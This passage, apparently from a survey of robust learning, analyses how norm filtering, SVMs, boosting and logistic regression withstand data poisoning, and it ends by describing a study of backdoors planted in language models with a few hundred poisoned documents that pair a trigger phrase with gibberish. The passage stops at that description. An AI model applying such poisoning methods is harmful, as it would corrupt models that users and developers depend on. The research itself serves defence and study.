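A defender who knows only that the clean data have mean zero and variance at most σ² in every direction needs a larger cut-off. With the radius R = 2σ√(d/η) from the previous section, the bad points that pass the filter can move the average by ηR = 2σ√(ηd). In 100 dimensions with σ = 1 and η = 1%, R is 200 and the shift can be as large as 2. This is more than twice the length of the clean average, so the adversary can reverse the classifier even if the data turn out to be Gaussian.

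Setting 2√(ηd) equal to 0.80(1 − η) gives a breakdown rate of about 0.16/d, which is 0.16% in 100 dimensions and 0.0016% in 10,000, or one example in about 63,000. The tolerance falls as 1/d instead of 1/√d. Below the breakdown rate, the shift also shrinks more slowly because the cut-off grows as η falls, so cutting the corruption to a quarter only halves the shift.

When the tails are heavy, the clean average is also shorter. Suppose the clean points are equally likely to lie in any direction and differ only in their norms. The length of the clean average is then proportional to the mean norm, but the variance depends on the mean squared norm, which a few long points can greatly increase. If 1% of the points are ten times as long as the others and the variance is 1 in every direction, the clean average has length 0.62 instead of 0.80.

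Much of the error comes from requiring the filter to keep nearly all the clean points. A filter of radius R discards at most a share q = dσ²/R² of them, which moves the clean average by at most σ√(q/(1 − q)), or about σ²√d/R when q is small. The bad points that remain move the average by at most about ηR. As R grows, the first bound falls and the second rises, and their sum is smallest near R = σ·d^(1/4)/√η, where it is about 2σ√η·d^(1/4).

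With d = 100, σ = 1 and η = 0.1%, this balanced radius is 100, compared with 632 for the cautious radius. It may remove up to 1% of the clean points, but it lowers the limit on the total shift from 0.65 to 0.20. The tolerance is again of order 1/√d if the clean average is comparable in length to σ. The shift still shrinks only in proportion to √η.

The radius matters even on data without heavy tails. The following table gives the worst error on standard Gaussian data when 0.1% of the retained points are bad.

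| Cut-off | 100 dimensions | 10,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, slightly above √d | 0.5% (R = 12) | 4.1% (R = 103) |
| Balanced, d^(1/4)/√η | 4.0% (R = 100) | 13% (R = 316) |
| Cautious, 2√(d/η) | 29% (R = 632) | 100% (R = 6,325) |

Existing algorithms differ in how much clean data they discard. *A Fast Spectral Algorithm for Mean Estimation with Sub-Gaussian Rates* (2019) first averages the data in groups, then discards a tenth of the group averages even though at most one in 200 is contaminated. The remaining averages lie within order √d standard deviations of the true mean, with no factor of 1/√η. The pruning step in *Mixture Models, Robustness, and Sum of Squares Proofs* (2017) keeps every uncorrupted point with high probability but guarantees only a radius of order d. A classifier that relied on such a radius alone would tolerate a corruption rate of order 1/d. That paper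 relies mainly on a later optimisation, and prunes only to keep the numbers in it manageable.

### Which steps need the Gaussian assumption

The argument about the ball around the clean average holds for any data, but the direction and length of that average, the size of R and the formula θ/π depend on the distribution.

The clean average points along w* only if the data are suitably symmetric. Gaussian data with unequal variances do not meet this condition. If two independent features have standard deviations 1 and 2 and the true weights are (1, 1), the clean average is proportional to (1, 4), and the classifier mislabels 10.8% of new points even without an adversary. Scaling each feature to variance 1 removes this error.

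Klivans and colleagues point out that averaging can be inaccurate on clean log-concave data, even after scaling gives the data variance 1 in every direction. (A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is a concave function, as for Gaussians and for uniform distributions on convex shapes.) For example, suppose the points are spread evenly over the square with corners (±1, ±1) and the true weights are (1, 0.5). The clean average is then proportional to (1, 0.36), which gives an error of 3.4%. Since no bad point causes this error, removing bad points cannot reduce it. For such data, Klivans and colleagues use the average only as a rough first classifier and combine many such classifiers by boosting, which retrains on reweighted examples.

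The length 0.80 is the mean distance of a Gaussian point from the true boundary. For other data whose clean average still points along w*, the formula uses the mean distance for that data instead. This distance can be tiny even when the variance has an upper limit, because most clean points may lie very near the boundary. If the clean points have a margin γ, the mean distance is at least γ.

The step from angle to error assumes that clean points are equally likely to lie in every direction of the plane. Without this assumption, a wedge of 8.7 degrees might contain no clean points, or most of them. A margin helps here too. If every clean point has norm at most R and lies at least γ from the true boundary, a classifier turned by θ makes no mistakes on these points when tan θ is below γ/R.

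### When the adversary replaces points

The proof applies unchanged under malicious noise because the remaining clean points are still a fair sample. Under strong contamination, the adversary chooses which clean points to delete, so the remaining ones are no longer independent draws from the clean distribution, as *Mixture Models, Robustness, and Sum of Squares Proofs* notes.

Klivans and colleagues split the average into all the clean points, minus the deleted ones, plus the bad ones, to account for clean points that their filter removes. The same split works for deletions by an adversary. If a is the average product of the deleted points, the weights become

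v = 0.80 w* − ηa + ηb.

In any one direction, the adversary does the most damage by deleting the points farthest out. With η = 1%, these are the Gaussian points more than 2.58 from the centre along that direction, and deleting them moves the average by at most 0.029. Adding this to the 0.12 from the bad points raises the error limit in the 100-dimensional example from 4.9% to 6.0%.

The effect of deletion is of order η√log(1/η) and does not grow with the dimension. In 10,000 dimensions with R = 103, deletion moves the average by at most 0.029, while inserted points can move it by up to 1.03. If the data satisfy only the variance limit, deletion can shift the average by 0.1σ, which is still small compared with the 2σ that inserted points can contribute in 100 dimensions under the cautious cut-off.

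The same calculation applies to an adversary who can change only labels. Flipping a label turns y·x into −y·x, so it moves the average twice as far as deleting the point. With 1% of the labels flipped, the shift is at most 0.058 and the error at most 2.3%, in any dimension. Kalai and colleagues prove the corresponding result that, for points on a sphere, averaging has an error of order η√log(1/η) when the adversary changes a share η of the labels. The factor of √d in the error therefore comes entirely from the adversary's ability to choose where the bad points lie.

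## What the filter does for support vector machines and logistic regression

The error formula for the averaging classifier assumes that the clean data is symmetric. For a support vector machine, limiting the norms of the training points bounds the error whatever the shape of the data, as long as the clean points have a margin. On Gaussian data, however, this bound is much weaker than the averaging formula.

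### The hinge-loss bound

Suppose n points remain after filtering, all with norm at most R. Suppose also that a share η of them are bad and that the clean ones lie at least γ from the true boundary. The support vector machine picks the weight vector with the lowest total hinge loss among those of length at most 1/γ.

One weight vector available to the support vector machine is w*/γ, the true classifier scaled to length 1/γ. With these weights, every clean point has a score y w·x of at least 1 and therefore no hinge loss. A bad point of norm at most R has a score of at least −R/γ, so its loss is at most 1 + R/γ. The total loss is therefore at most ηn(1 + R/γ).

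The trained classifier has the lowest total, so its loss is no higher. Each clean point that it mislabels has a score of zero or less and costs at least 1. It can therefore mislabel at most ηn(1 + R/γ) of the (1 − η)n clean points, and its error on the clean training points is at most

η(1 + R/γ) / (1 − η).

With η = 1% and R/γ = 10, this is 11.1%. With R/γ = 100 it is 102%, which guarantees nothing.

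*Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) proves nearly the same bound, but also counts errors on the bad points. The failure at R/γ = 100 can actually happen in training. In the opening example of a hundred clean points with a margin of 1, a single bad point reversed the support vector machine once that point lay more than 100 from the origin. A similar example by Ben-David and colleagues shows that training can mislabel every clean point at any corruption rate above γ/(R + γ), which is 0.99% here.

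In high dimensions, R/γ is often this large. With 10,000 features of variance 1, the cut-off has to be slightly above 100 to keep most of the clean data, so a margin of 1 is too small to guarantee anything at η = 1%. As with averaging, the tolerance falls as 1/√d if the margin stays the same.

The guarantee holds for any limit on the weights that is loose enough to allow w*/γ, so it still holds if a user underestimates the margin and sets a looser limit. Many implementations instead add a penalty λ‖w‖² to the total loss. This adds λ/γ² to the true classifier's loss and λ/(γ²(1 − η)n) to the bound.

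The bound covers only the clean points that the filter keeps. If the filter discards 5% of the clean data, the classifier could mislabel all of those points, so a bound of 11.1% on the rest becomes 15.6% on all the clean data.

Filtering around class centres lowers the error bound somewhat. Suppose each class centre lies a distance m from the true boundary, on the correct side, and the filter keeps points within R of the centre of their labelled class. A bad point that passes the filter can then lie at most R − m past the boundary, so its loss under the true classifier is at most 1 + (R − m)/γ. If R = 10γ and m = 3γ, the largest loss falls from 11 to 8, and the error bound at η = 1% falls from 11.1% to 8.1%. This assumes the defender knows the class centres. An error of δ in a centre can raise the largest loss by as much as δ/γ.

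Gaussian data have no margin, because some points lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. The argument still works if the defender picks a value of γ and adds the loss of the clean points within γ of the boundary, which is at most 1 each. For standard Gaussian data, this loss averages about 0.4γ per clean point. With 100 dimensions, R = 12 and η = 0.1%, the best choice is γ ≈ 0.17, which gives a bound of 14%. The averaging classifier's worst error under the same conditions is 0.5%. The hinge-loss bound is so much weaker because it assumes the entire loss could come from misclassified clean points with a loss of exactly 1 each. The bound doesn't show that a support vector machine actually does this badly on Gaussian data. A later section covers experiments with attacks on filtered support vector machines.

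### Why other convex losses do no better

For a small target error ε, the hinge-loss bound allows a corruption rate of about εγ/R. This rate has the same form as the limit that Long and Servedio proved for convex losses on points of norm at most 1, so in the worst case only the constant can improve.

The proof places the clean points at only two positions in the plane. With ε = 5% and γ = 0.1, the true weights are (0.995, 0.1), 90% of the clean points are at (0, 1), and the other 10% are at about (0.1, 0). All the clean points have the label +1 and lie exactly 0.1 from the boundary. The adversary places half of its points at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1), all with the label −1. The second half only ensures that the loss has a minimum.

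The clean points at (0.1, 0) are classified correctly only if the first weight is positive. They push this weight up, and the bad points at (1, 0) push it down. When the weight is zero, all these points have a score of zero, so any convex loss has the same slope at each of them. Their influence on the weight then depends only on their first coordinates, so one bad point cancels about ten clean ones. At η = 2%, the bad points at (1, 0) make up 1% of the data, just enough to outweigh the clean points. The first weight becomes negative, and the classifier mislabels 10% of the clean data, twice the target. The hinge-loss bound for this case is 22%, about twice the actual error.

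A norm filter cannot stop this attack, because the bad points have norm 1, the same as 90% of the clean points. A smooth penalty on each weight, such as the sum of squares, doesn't stop it either, because the penalty has zero slope at zero weight and so doesn't affect the balance between the clean and bad points there. Long and Servedio's theorem sets the noise rate at 16εγ, several times higher than the example needs, to allow for random variation in the sample.

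The choice of loss still matters. Ben-David and colleagues proved that every convex loss has a worst-case error of at least half the hinge-loss bound, up to a maximum of 50%, so the hinge loss is within a factor of two of the best. With the squared hinge loss, the worst-case error can grow as (R/γ)², and with the exponential loss it can grow exponentially in R/γ. Both losses get steeper as a point moves further onto the wrong side, so distant bad points have more influence on the weights. The hinge and logistic losses both have a slope of at most 1, and their worst cases are similar when R/γ is large.

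### Capping the weight of each example

Boosting combines many weak classifiers, which need only be slightly better than guessing. After each round, it gives more weight to the examples they have got wrong so far. Many of these examples may be corrupted, in which case the next weak classifier trains mostly on corrupted data.

Servedio (2003), in *Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise*, illustrates the danger using a weak learner that tolerates up to 10% bad data. Only 1% of the training examples are bad, but if boosting can raise an example's weight to twenty times the average, they may carry 20% of the total weight, and the weak learner may fail. Capping each weight at ten times the average keeps their share to at most 10%.

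Servedio's algorithm, SmoothBoost, enforces such a cap. Every example starts with a weight of 1, the maximum. Its weight drops only when the weak classifiers so far have together got it right by more than a set amount. The algorithm stops when the average weight falls below κ, the share of training examples that the final classifier may get wrong. Until then, the total weight is at least κn, so each example has at most 1/(κn) of the total, and the bad examples together have at most η/κ.

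The weak learner is the averaging classifier from the previous section, with weighted examples. Each clean product y·x has a component of at least γ along w*, and each bad one has a component of at least −R. The weighted average therefore has a component of at least

(1 − η/κ)γ − (η/κ)R

along w*. If η is at most κγ/(4R), this is at least γ/2, which is enough for boosting to continue. Servedio sets κ = ε/4 and, after allowing for sampling error, proves that the method reaches error ε when η is at most εγ/(32R).

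An example's influence on the average is its weight times its norm. The proof needs both the cap, which limits the weight, and the norm filter, which limits the norm. A support vector machine has a similar cap built in, because each example with positive hinge loss has a weight of exactly 1 in the gradient. The boosting algorithm AdaBoost minimises the exponential loss and does not cap the weights. Servedio cites Thomas Dietterich's suggestion that AdaBoost can do poorly on noisy data because it puts a lot of weight on a few noisy examples.

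The guarantee for SmoothBoost has the same form as the hinge-loss bound but a much worse constant. With R/γ = 10 and a target error of 11.1%, it allows a corruption rate of about 0.035%, while the hinge-loss bound allows 1%. Part of the gap arises because Servedio's constant accounts for sampling error and the hinge-loss bound does not. A different cap would not change the form of the result. Servedio shows that no boosting algorithm can have a cap 64 times tighter and still work with every weak learner, because such an algorithm would exceed Kearns and Li's limit on noise tolerance.

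Long and Servedio raised the tolerance slightly by changing the weak learner. Their learner draws about log(1/γ) random hyperplanes through the origin and takes a majority vote of their labels. It repeats this many times and keeps the vote with the fewest errors on the weighted data. Since the candidates don't depend on the training data, the adversary can influence only the choice among them. The tolerance rises to order εγ√log(1/γ), an improvement by a factor of about two at γ = 0.01. The limit doesn't apply to this method because it doesn't minimise a convex loss, but it outputs a vote over many hyperplanes rather than a single linear classifier.

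### When the clean points lie close together

In Long and Servedio's example, the classifier misclassifies an isolated group of clean points. Talwar (2020), in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, proved that a support vector machine does much better when few clean points are isolated. Talwar's condition uses sets called pancakes. For a clean example (z, y) and a unit vector v, the pancake of width τ contains every example (x, y′) for which y′(v·x) is within τ of y(v·z). Once each point is multiplied by its label, the pancake is a flat slab perpendicular to v.

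A pancake is ρ-dense if it contains at least a fraction ρ of the clean data. The dense pancake condition requires that, in every direction v, all but a fraction β of the clean points have a ρ-dense pancake. If the condition holds with τ = γ/2, η is below a constant times ργ/R, and there are enough examples, then the support vector machine has an error of at most β on clean data.

The proof looks at the gradient of the total loss. Suppose that the trained classifier w, with length at most 1/γ, mislabels a clean point z whose pancake in the direction of w is dense:

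1. Since z is on the wrong side, every point in its pancake is at most γ/2 past the boundary on the correct side.
2. Multiplying by the length of w turns this into a score of at most 1/2. Every point in the pancake therefore has positive hinge loss and pulls on the weights at full strength.
3. Each clean point in the pancake pulls with a component of at least γ along w*. There are at least ρ(1 − η)n of them, so their total pull is at least ρ(1 − η)nγ.
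4. Clean points outside the pancake either pull towards w* too or have no effect.
5. The bad points can pull the other way with a total strength of at most ηnR.

When w is shorter than the limit 1/γ, the pulls must cancel at a minimum of the loss. They cannot cancel if ρ(1 − η)γ exceeds ηR, so in that case the classifier cannot have mislabelled z. When w reaches the limit, only the parts of the pulls at right angles to w have to cancel. The same argument works with the part of w* at right angles to w, but the lower bound on the pull of each clean point in the pancake falls from γ to √(γ² − τ²), or 0.87γ.

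The norms of the bad points matter only in step 5. Talwar measures the bad points' combined influence by the length of the longest sum of any subset of them, and the norm filter keeps that length below ηnR.

For two Gaussian classes with a large margin, the support vector machine's error can be far below the hinge-loss bound. Suppose the data have 10,000 features of variance 1, with class centres at μ and −μ, where ‖μ‖ = 15. A cut-off of R = 104 keeps nearly all the clean points, and 99.87% of them lie at least γ = 12 from the boundary. In any direction, the products y·x are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, so 99.7% of them are within 3 of their mean and therefore within 6, or γ/2, of each other. Apart from sampling error, the support vector machine then has an error of at most 0.4% for corruption rates up to 8.9%, while the hinge-loss bound at 8.9% is 94%. In this calculation,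 the few clean points inside the margin count as both errors and bad points, as Talwar suggests.

The averaging classifier does even better on these data. By the formula from the previous section, its error stays below 0.1% even at η = 12%. Talwar's result is more useful for less symmetric data, where averaging can be wrong even without an adversary. It covers classes made up of several clusters, if each cluster is log-concave and the margin is wide enough.

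The result is consistent with Long and Servedio's limit. In their example, only the 10% of clean points at (0.1, 0) lie in the relevant pancake, so ρ = 2ε and Talwar's tolerance ργ is again of order εγ. The tolerance is independent of the target error only when ρ is also independent of it.

Shen notes that the margin γ has to grow with log(1/ε), where ε is the target error, as in Shen's own theorem. Once the margin is that wide, the error can be far below the corruption rate, as in the Gaussian example. Kearns and Li's limit of η/(1 − η) rules this out for arbitrary data but not for data with this structure.

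The limit on the weights matters more here than for the hinge-loss bound. A looser limit allows a longer weight vector, so only points closer to the boundary are certain to have scores of at most 1/2. The pancakes then have to be thinner and may contain fewer clean points. Since the proof uses only the direction of the trained classifier, a defender with a clean validation set can check how dense the pancakes are in that one direction.

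If the adversary can change only labels, the bad points are clean points with flipped labels, and their pulls mostly point in different directions. Talwar shows that for log-concave data with norms of about 1, the combined pull of m such points is of order m/√d instead of m, up to a logarithm and a term for the class centres. A support vector machine can then tolerate a constant share of flipped labels with a margin of only C/√d, if the constant C is large enough for the target error.

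Shen limits the same combined pull under malicious noise by giving suspicious points less weight in the hinge loss, so the noise rate the method tolerates no longer depends on γ. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Zeng and Shen, 2025) extends the approach to classifiers that use only s of the d features, using on the order of s² log⁵ d examples.

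### Logistic regression

Logistic regression minimises log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), summed over the training set. Like the hinge loss, this grows linearly for points far on the wrong side. A mislabelled point has a loss of at least log 2, or 0.69, but correctly labelled points also have some loss. Increasing the length of the weight vector reduces the loss on clean points and increases it on bad ones. With η = 1% and R/γ = 10, the best length for the true classifier is about 2.2/γ. The argument used for the hinge loss then bounds the error at 47%, compared with 11% for the support vector machine. Talwar's proof also applies to a logistic loss made flat for scores above 1, so that points well on the correct side no longer affect the weights.

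*Robust Logistic Regression and Classification* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2014) proposes a method that starts with a norm filter, which discards every example whose norm exceeds a threshold. The method then chooses the weights w, with length at most 1, that maximise a trimmed sum of the scores y w·x. This sum includes only the smallest scores, as many as there are clean examples. The maximum can be found with a linear programme that has one added constraint on the length of w.

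Without trimming, the vector of length 1 with the largest total score is the averaging classifier, which points along the sum of the products y·x. Trimming prevents a distant bad point from pulling the weights towards itself, because if w points towards it, its score becomes one of the largest and the sum leaves it out. However, a bad point with a very negative score under the true classifier w* stays in the sum and lowers the total for w*. Only the norm filter limits how negative that score can be.

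For features of variance 1, the threshold is R = 4√(ln d + ln n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of clean examples. This threshold is too small in high dimensions because it lacks a factor of √d. With 1,000 features and 10,000 clean examples, it is 16, while a typical clean Gaussian point has norm 32, so the filter would discard essentially all the clean data. Feng and colleagues confirmed to a reviewer, on the NeurIPS review page for *Robust Logistic Regression and Classification*, that the lemma behind the threshold applies to single coordinates, not whole vectors. A defender should use a cut-off slightly above √d.

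For large samples with variance 1 in every direction, the guarantee is that the learned weights lie within about 3.54λ of the true weights, which have length 1. Here λ is the ratio of bad to clean examples. Two vectors of length at most 1 can be at most 2 apart, so the bound is non-trivial for λ up to 0.56, or a corruption rate of 36%. If the labels follow a linear boundary exactly, the leading term of the bound falls to 2λ.

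This guarantee appears to be wrong for an adversary who knows the threshold. With 20 features, a million clean examples and λ = 0.1, the threshold is 16.4. Suppose the adversary puts all its points at −16w* with the label +1. For any w with a positive component c along w*, the clean scores average 0.41c and the bad scores are all −16c. The trimmed sum, divided by the number of clean examples, is at most (0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 16)c, which is negative. Setting w to zero gives a sum of zero, so the method never chooses weights with a positive component along w*. The learned weights are therefore at least 1 away from the true ones, but the published bound, including its terms for sample size, is 0.56.

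The same attack works at any corruption rate above about 2.4%, and this threshold falls roughly as 1/R, as it does for averaging. A possible explanation is that the bound measures the surviving outliers on data scaled to variance 1/n but the clean signal on data with variance 1. This mismatch would make the outliers look harmless in large samples.

Feng and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data with 20 features and 1,000 clean examples. They drew each coordinate of the outliers at random between −10 and 10 and gave each outlier the opposite of the label the true rule would assign. Once λ reached 0.3, the weights from ordinary logistic regression were at a distance of about 1.3 from the true weights, while all-zero weights would be at a distance of 1. The full method's distance stayed at about 0.5 even at λ = 0.8. Adding only the norm filter to logistic regression reduced the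 distance, but it still exceeded 1 at λ = 0.5. Feng and colleagues conclude that trimming contributes more than the filter.

The simulation is weak evidence on that point. For these data, the published cut-off is about 12.6 and the outliers typically have norm 26, so the filter should have removed nearly all of them. The experiments probably used a looser cut-off, which fits what Feng and colleagues told the reviewers, that the filter removed none of the clean points. The outliers were also drawn at random rather than placed to exploit the cut-off.

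In their reply to the reviewers, Feng and colleagues say that the method needs only an upper bound on the number of bad examples. They say this bound can be as high as half the dataset, although overestimating wastes clean examples. Robustness also reduces accuracy when nobody has corrupted the data. On 1,000 clean examples, the method's weights were 0.13 from the true ones, compared with 0.06 for ordinary logistic regression.

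## How much data the filter needs, and what more data cannot repair

The averaging formula assumes unlimited data, and the hinge-loss bound applies only to mistakes on the training points. In both cases, a finite sample adds an error that is unrelated to the adversary and shrinks as n grows.

### The sampling term for averaging

With Gaussian data, the average of the clean products y·x misses its expected value by a distance of about √(d/n). *Introduction to Robust Statistics* notes that no estimator of a Gaussian mean can do better than this order from n samples. The bad points can move the average by a further ηR. By the triangle inequality, the two displacements together are no longer than ηR + √(d/n), so the bound on the angle between the trained and the true classifier becomes

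sin θ ≤ (ηR + √(d/n)) / (0.80(1 − η)).

The error is still θ/π. The last column of the table gives this bound for d = 100, η = 1% and R = 12.

| n | √(d/n) | Error with no adversary | Worst error if the adversary cannot see the sample | Bound for any adversary who adds points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 12% | 14% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 3.9% | 6.3% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 1.3% | 5.0% | 6.1% |
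| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.4% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

The last two columns differ because the sampling error points in a random direction, which in 100 dimensions is almost at right angles to any direction the adversary picks in advance. At n = 10,000, displacements of 0.12 and 0.10 therefore combine to about 0.16 rather than their sum, 0.22. An adversary who sees the clean sample first can line up the bad points with the sampling error, which raises the classifier's error to 8.8%, close to the bound.

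The sampling and corruption terms in the bound are equal when n = d/(ηR)², which is about 7,000 here. Since R is close to √d, this is roughly 1/η² examples for any number of features. With a hundred times as many examples, about 700,000, the sampling term is a tenth of the corruption term. Against an adversary who cannot see the sample, 100,000 examples are enough, and a tenfold increase lowers the error only from 5.0% to 4.9%. Halving the corruption rate instead would lower it to about 2.4%.

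In very high dimensions, the sampling term can be the larger problem. With 10,000 features and 10,000 examples, it is 1.0, which is more than the length of the clean average, and the averaging classifier has an error of about 29% even without an adversary.

For heavy-tailed data with the cautious cut-off R = 2σ√(d/η), the possible shift of 2σ√(ηd) exceeds the typical sampling error once n is above 1/(4η), which is 25 examples at η = 1%. A defender who uses this cut-off therefore gains little accuracy from more data.

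### The sampling term for support vector machines

To extend the hinge-loss bound to fresh data, the defender needs to know how much the average hinge loss on new clean points can exceed the average on the clean training points. Li and colleagues quote a standard bound on this gap. When the points have norm at most R and the weight vectors have length at most 1/γ, the gap is of order R/(γ√n), and its average over samples is at most about 2R/(γ√n). The bound covers all such weight vectors at once, which matters because the adversary influences which one the training picks.

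With R/γ = 10 and η = 1%, the average hinge loss on the clean training points is at most 11.1%, which is the corruption term. The sampling term adds 20% at n = 10,000, 6.3% at 100,000 and 2% at 1,000,000, for totals of 31%, 17% and 13%. A guarantee that holds for 99% of samples needs a sampling term nearly twice as large. If R/γ is large, the sampling term equals the corruption term at about 4/η² examples, so the crossover again depends only on the corruption rate.

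These calculations assume that the defender fixed the centre and the cut-off in advance. If the cut-off is a quantile of the same data, the retained clean points are not quite independent draws. The effect is limited because, with high probability, the share of clean training points inside a ball differs from the true probability by at most order √(d/n) for all balls simultaneously.

### Learning from fewer examples

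Averaging uses data inefficiently. Even without an adversary, it needs about 0.16·d/ε² Gaussian examples to reach an error of ε, or 160,000 for an error of 1% in 100 dimensions. *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Shen, 2021) proves that another method needs only on the order of d/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the data are log-concave, with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction, and that the rate of malicious noise is at most a constant times ε.

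Awasthi and colleagues' method works in about log(1/ε) phases. Each phase down-weights suspicious points in a narrow band around the current boundary, then trains only on the points in that band. The band halves in width from one phase to the next, and each band needs about d points, up to logarithmic factors. The last band has a width of order ε, so only about an ε fraction of fresh points falls inside it, and collecting d of them takes about d/ε draws.

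The original analysis of this algorithm required about d³ examples, where d is the number of dimensions, and a later one required about d². Shen improved the proof without changing the algorithm, reducing the requirement to about d. In 100 dimensions, d³ is 10,000 times d, so the sample size in a theorem can greatly overstate what a method needs.

### How the filter steadies the clean sample

With heavy-tailed data, the norm filter is useful even for the clean points. Methods that look for corruption often rely on the sample covariance, which gives the variance of the training points in every direction. These methods need the sample variance of the clean points to roughly match the true variance in every direction, and a limit on the true variance does not ensure that.

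Suppose we draw 10,000 clean points in 100 dimensions. Each point has a one in 10,000 chance of lying at distance 707 from the centre in a random direction, and is otherwise Gaussian with variance 0.5 in every direction. The rare distant points contribute half of the total variance, which is 1 in every direction. A sample has a 63% chance of containing at least one of them, and a single one raises the sample variance in its direction to about 50. A larger sample does not solve the problem in general, because for ten times as many examples there is another distribution with the same variance whose distant points are ten times rarer and about three times as far away.

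The cautious cut-off R = 2σ√(d/η) is 200 at η = 1%, so it removes these points. Each remaining point adds at most R²/n = 4σ²d/(ηn) to the sample variance in any direction, which is less than σ² once n exceeds 4d/η, or 40,000 in this example. Several remaining points could still lie in nearly the same direction by chance, and ruling that out for every direction takes somewhat more data.

Li and colleagues cite a theorem that the clean points within this cut-off are stable once the sample size reaches order (d log d)/η, plus a term for the desired confidence. These points are stable because their sample variance is bounded in every direction.

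The theorem leaves out the constants, but a matrix Chernoff inequality, the same kind of tool that Shen uses, gives an idea of their size. With d = 100, η = 1% and the cautious cut-off, the inequality requires about 950,000 examples to be 99% sure that the sample variance stays below 2σ² in every direction, and about 91,000 to be as sure that it stays below 5σ². If the clean data were Gaussian, the largest sample variance would be about 1.2σ² with only 10,000 examples.

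A smaller cut-off R reduces the data needed, because the required number of examples is proportional to R². At the balanced radius σ·d^(1/4)/√η, about 32σ here, roughly 24,000 examples keep the variance below 2σ². At this radius, the filter may discard up to 10% of the clean points, ten times the share the adversary controls.

### From stability to a trained classifier

Li and colleagues use this stability to derive a guarantee for classifiers trained with the hinge loss under strong contamination. They also want the classifier to work on test data that differ slightly from the clean distribution. For the hinge loss, this amounts to adding a penalty ρ‖w‖, where ρ limits how far the test distribution may shift. Setting ρ to zero gives the ordinary problem.

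The proof counts discarded clean points as extra corruption. Of n clean points, at least (1 − η)n lie in the ball of radius 2σ√(d/η), and the adversary then replaces ηn points of its choice. The resulting training set is no worse than one in which the adversary started with stable points and replaced a fraction 2η of them. Doubling the corruption rate changes only the constants in the result.

Li and colleagues prove a bound of order σ√η·‖w*‖, where w* here is the weight vector with the lowest loss on the stable points. If w* has length 1/γ, where γ is the margin, their bound is of order σ√η/γ. The norm cut alone would not give this. With this cut-off, the hinge-loss argument bounds the extra loss only by about ηR/γ, or 2σ√(ηd)/γ, which is larger by a factor of order √d.

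Robust mean estimation removes that factor. Each training step needs an average of the vectors βx over the clean examples, where β is a bounded number that reflects the slope of the loss at each example. Stable points remain stable even when each is multiplied by a different bounded number. The algorithm can therefore estimate the average by repeatedly finding the direction of greatest variance and down-weighting the points that are extreme in that direction. The estimate's error is of order σ√η, and training takes on the order of 1/√η steps.

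The algorithm updates the numbers β from the raw data, including the bad points. This is safe because each example's β depends only on that example and the current weights. A bad point can distort its own β, but the robust estimate limits its effect on everything else.

The bound is useful only if w* is not too long. Without a margin, longer weights may keep lowering the hinge loss, and the bound grows with them. For this case, Li and colleagues assume that few clean points lie near any boundary: for a suitable λ and a constant B, at most a share Bλ of them is within λσ of any hyperplane through the origin. They then limit the weights to length 1/(λσ) and add up the costs:

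- Shortening the weights raises the loss only for points within λσ of the boundary, by at most 2 each, so it adds at most 2Bλ to the average.
- Corruption adds a loss of order σ√η/(λσ), or √η/λ.

The two costs balance at λ = η^(1/4), so the hinge loss exceeds its lowest possible value by order η^(1/4). This result also relies on discarding training points by norm, at a much larger radius of 80σ√(d/η), to keep the average loss on the remaining clean points close to its expected value. The sample size is of order d log(d/η)/η.

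With all constants set to 1, the η^(1/4) bound is 32% at η = 1% and 10% at η = 0.01%. The corruption rate has to fall by a factor of 16 to halve the bound. The bound is weak compared with the averaging classifier's 4.9% on Gaussian data in 100 dimensions, but it does not grow with the dimension, and it holds for heavy-tailed data and for labels that do not follow a linear rule.

### A fixed share of bad points and a fixed number

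In all these bounds, n appears only in the sampling terms. If the adversary controls a fixed share of the data, collecting more data adds corrupted examples in the same proportion, and the corruption term stays the same.

Part of the error that more data cannot repair would remain with any learning method. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* proves that an adversary who can both remove and insert a share η of the data can make two clean distributions indistinguishable at any sample size, if they differ by at most 2η in total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event). Suppose two linear classifiers disagree on 2% of clean points. An adversary with η = 1% can flip half the labels in the disputed region, so that the training data look the same whichever classifier is correct. Any learner then has an error of at least 1% in one of the two cases.

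Filtering repeatedly does not remove the corruption term either. Li and colleagues describe standard Gaussian data in which a share η are outliers, all at one point at distance √d from the centre. The filter repeatedly discards the share η of points farthest from the current mean and recomputes the mean. It never removes the outliers, however large the sample, so the mean stays off by at least about η√d. Li and colleagues suggest that the mean may drift towards the outliers, but with d = 100 and η = 1%, the first round increases the mean's error only from 0.100 to about 0.101.

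More data reduces the harm from corruption when the adversary can insert only a fixed number k of bad points, because the corruption rate k/n then falls as the sample size n grows. For averaging on Gaussian data, the bad points move the average by at most about kR/n, which shrinks faster than the sampling error. With d = 100, R = 12 and 100 bad points, the error bound falls from 9.0% at n = 10,000 to 1.7% at 100,000 and about 0.45% at 1,000,000, where the error would be 0.4% even without an adversary.

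This depends on the norm filter, because without it a single distant point can still reverse the averaging classifier at any sample size.

For heavy-tailed data with the cautious cut-off, a fixed number k of bad points loses its influence more slowly as the sample size n grows. With η = k/n, the possible shift is 2σ√(kd/n). This shrinks at the same rate as the sampling error but is 2√k times as large, so 100 bad points can cause a shift 20 times the sampling error at any sample size.

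Whether more data help therefore depends on where they come from. Suppose a defender has 10,000 examples, 1% of them bad, and adds 90,000 more. If these come from the same open channel, such as user accounts that anyone can create, η stays at 1% and the averaging bound falls from 9.0% to 6.1%. If they come from a verified source, η drops to 0.1% and the bound falls to 1.7%.

### Backdoors in language models

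For a different kind of attack, a fixed number of bad examples can remain effective however much clean data there is. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained large language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor, so that the model would produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

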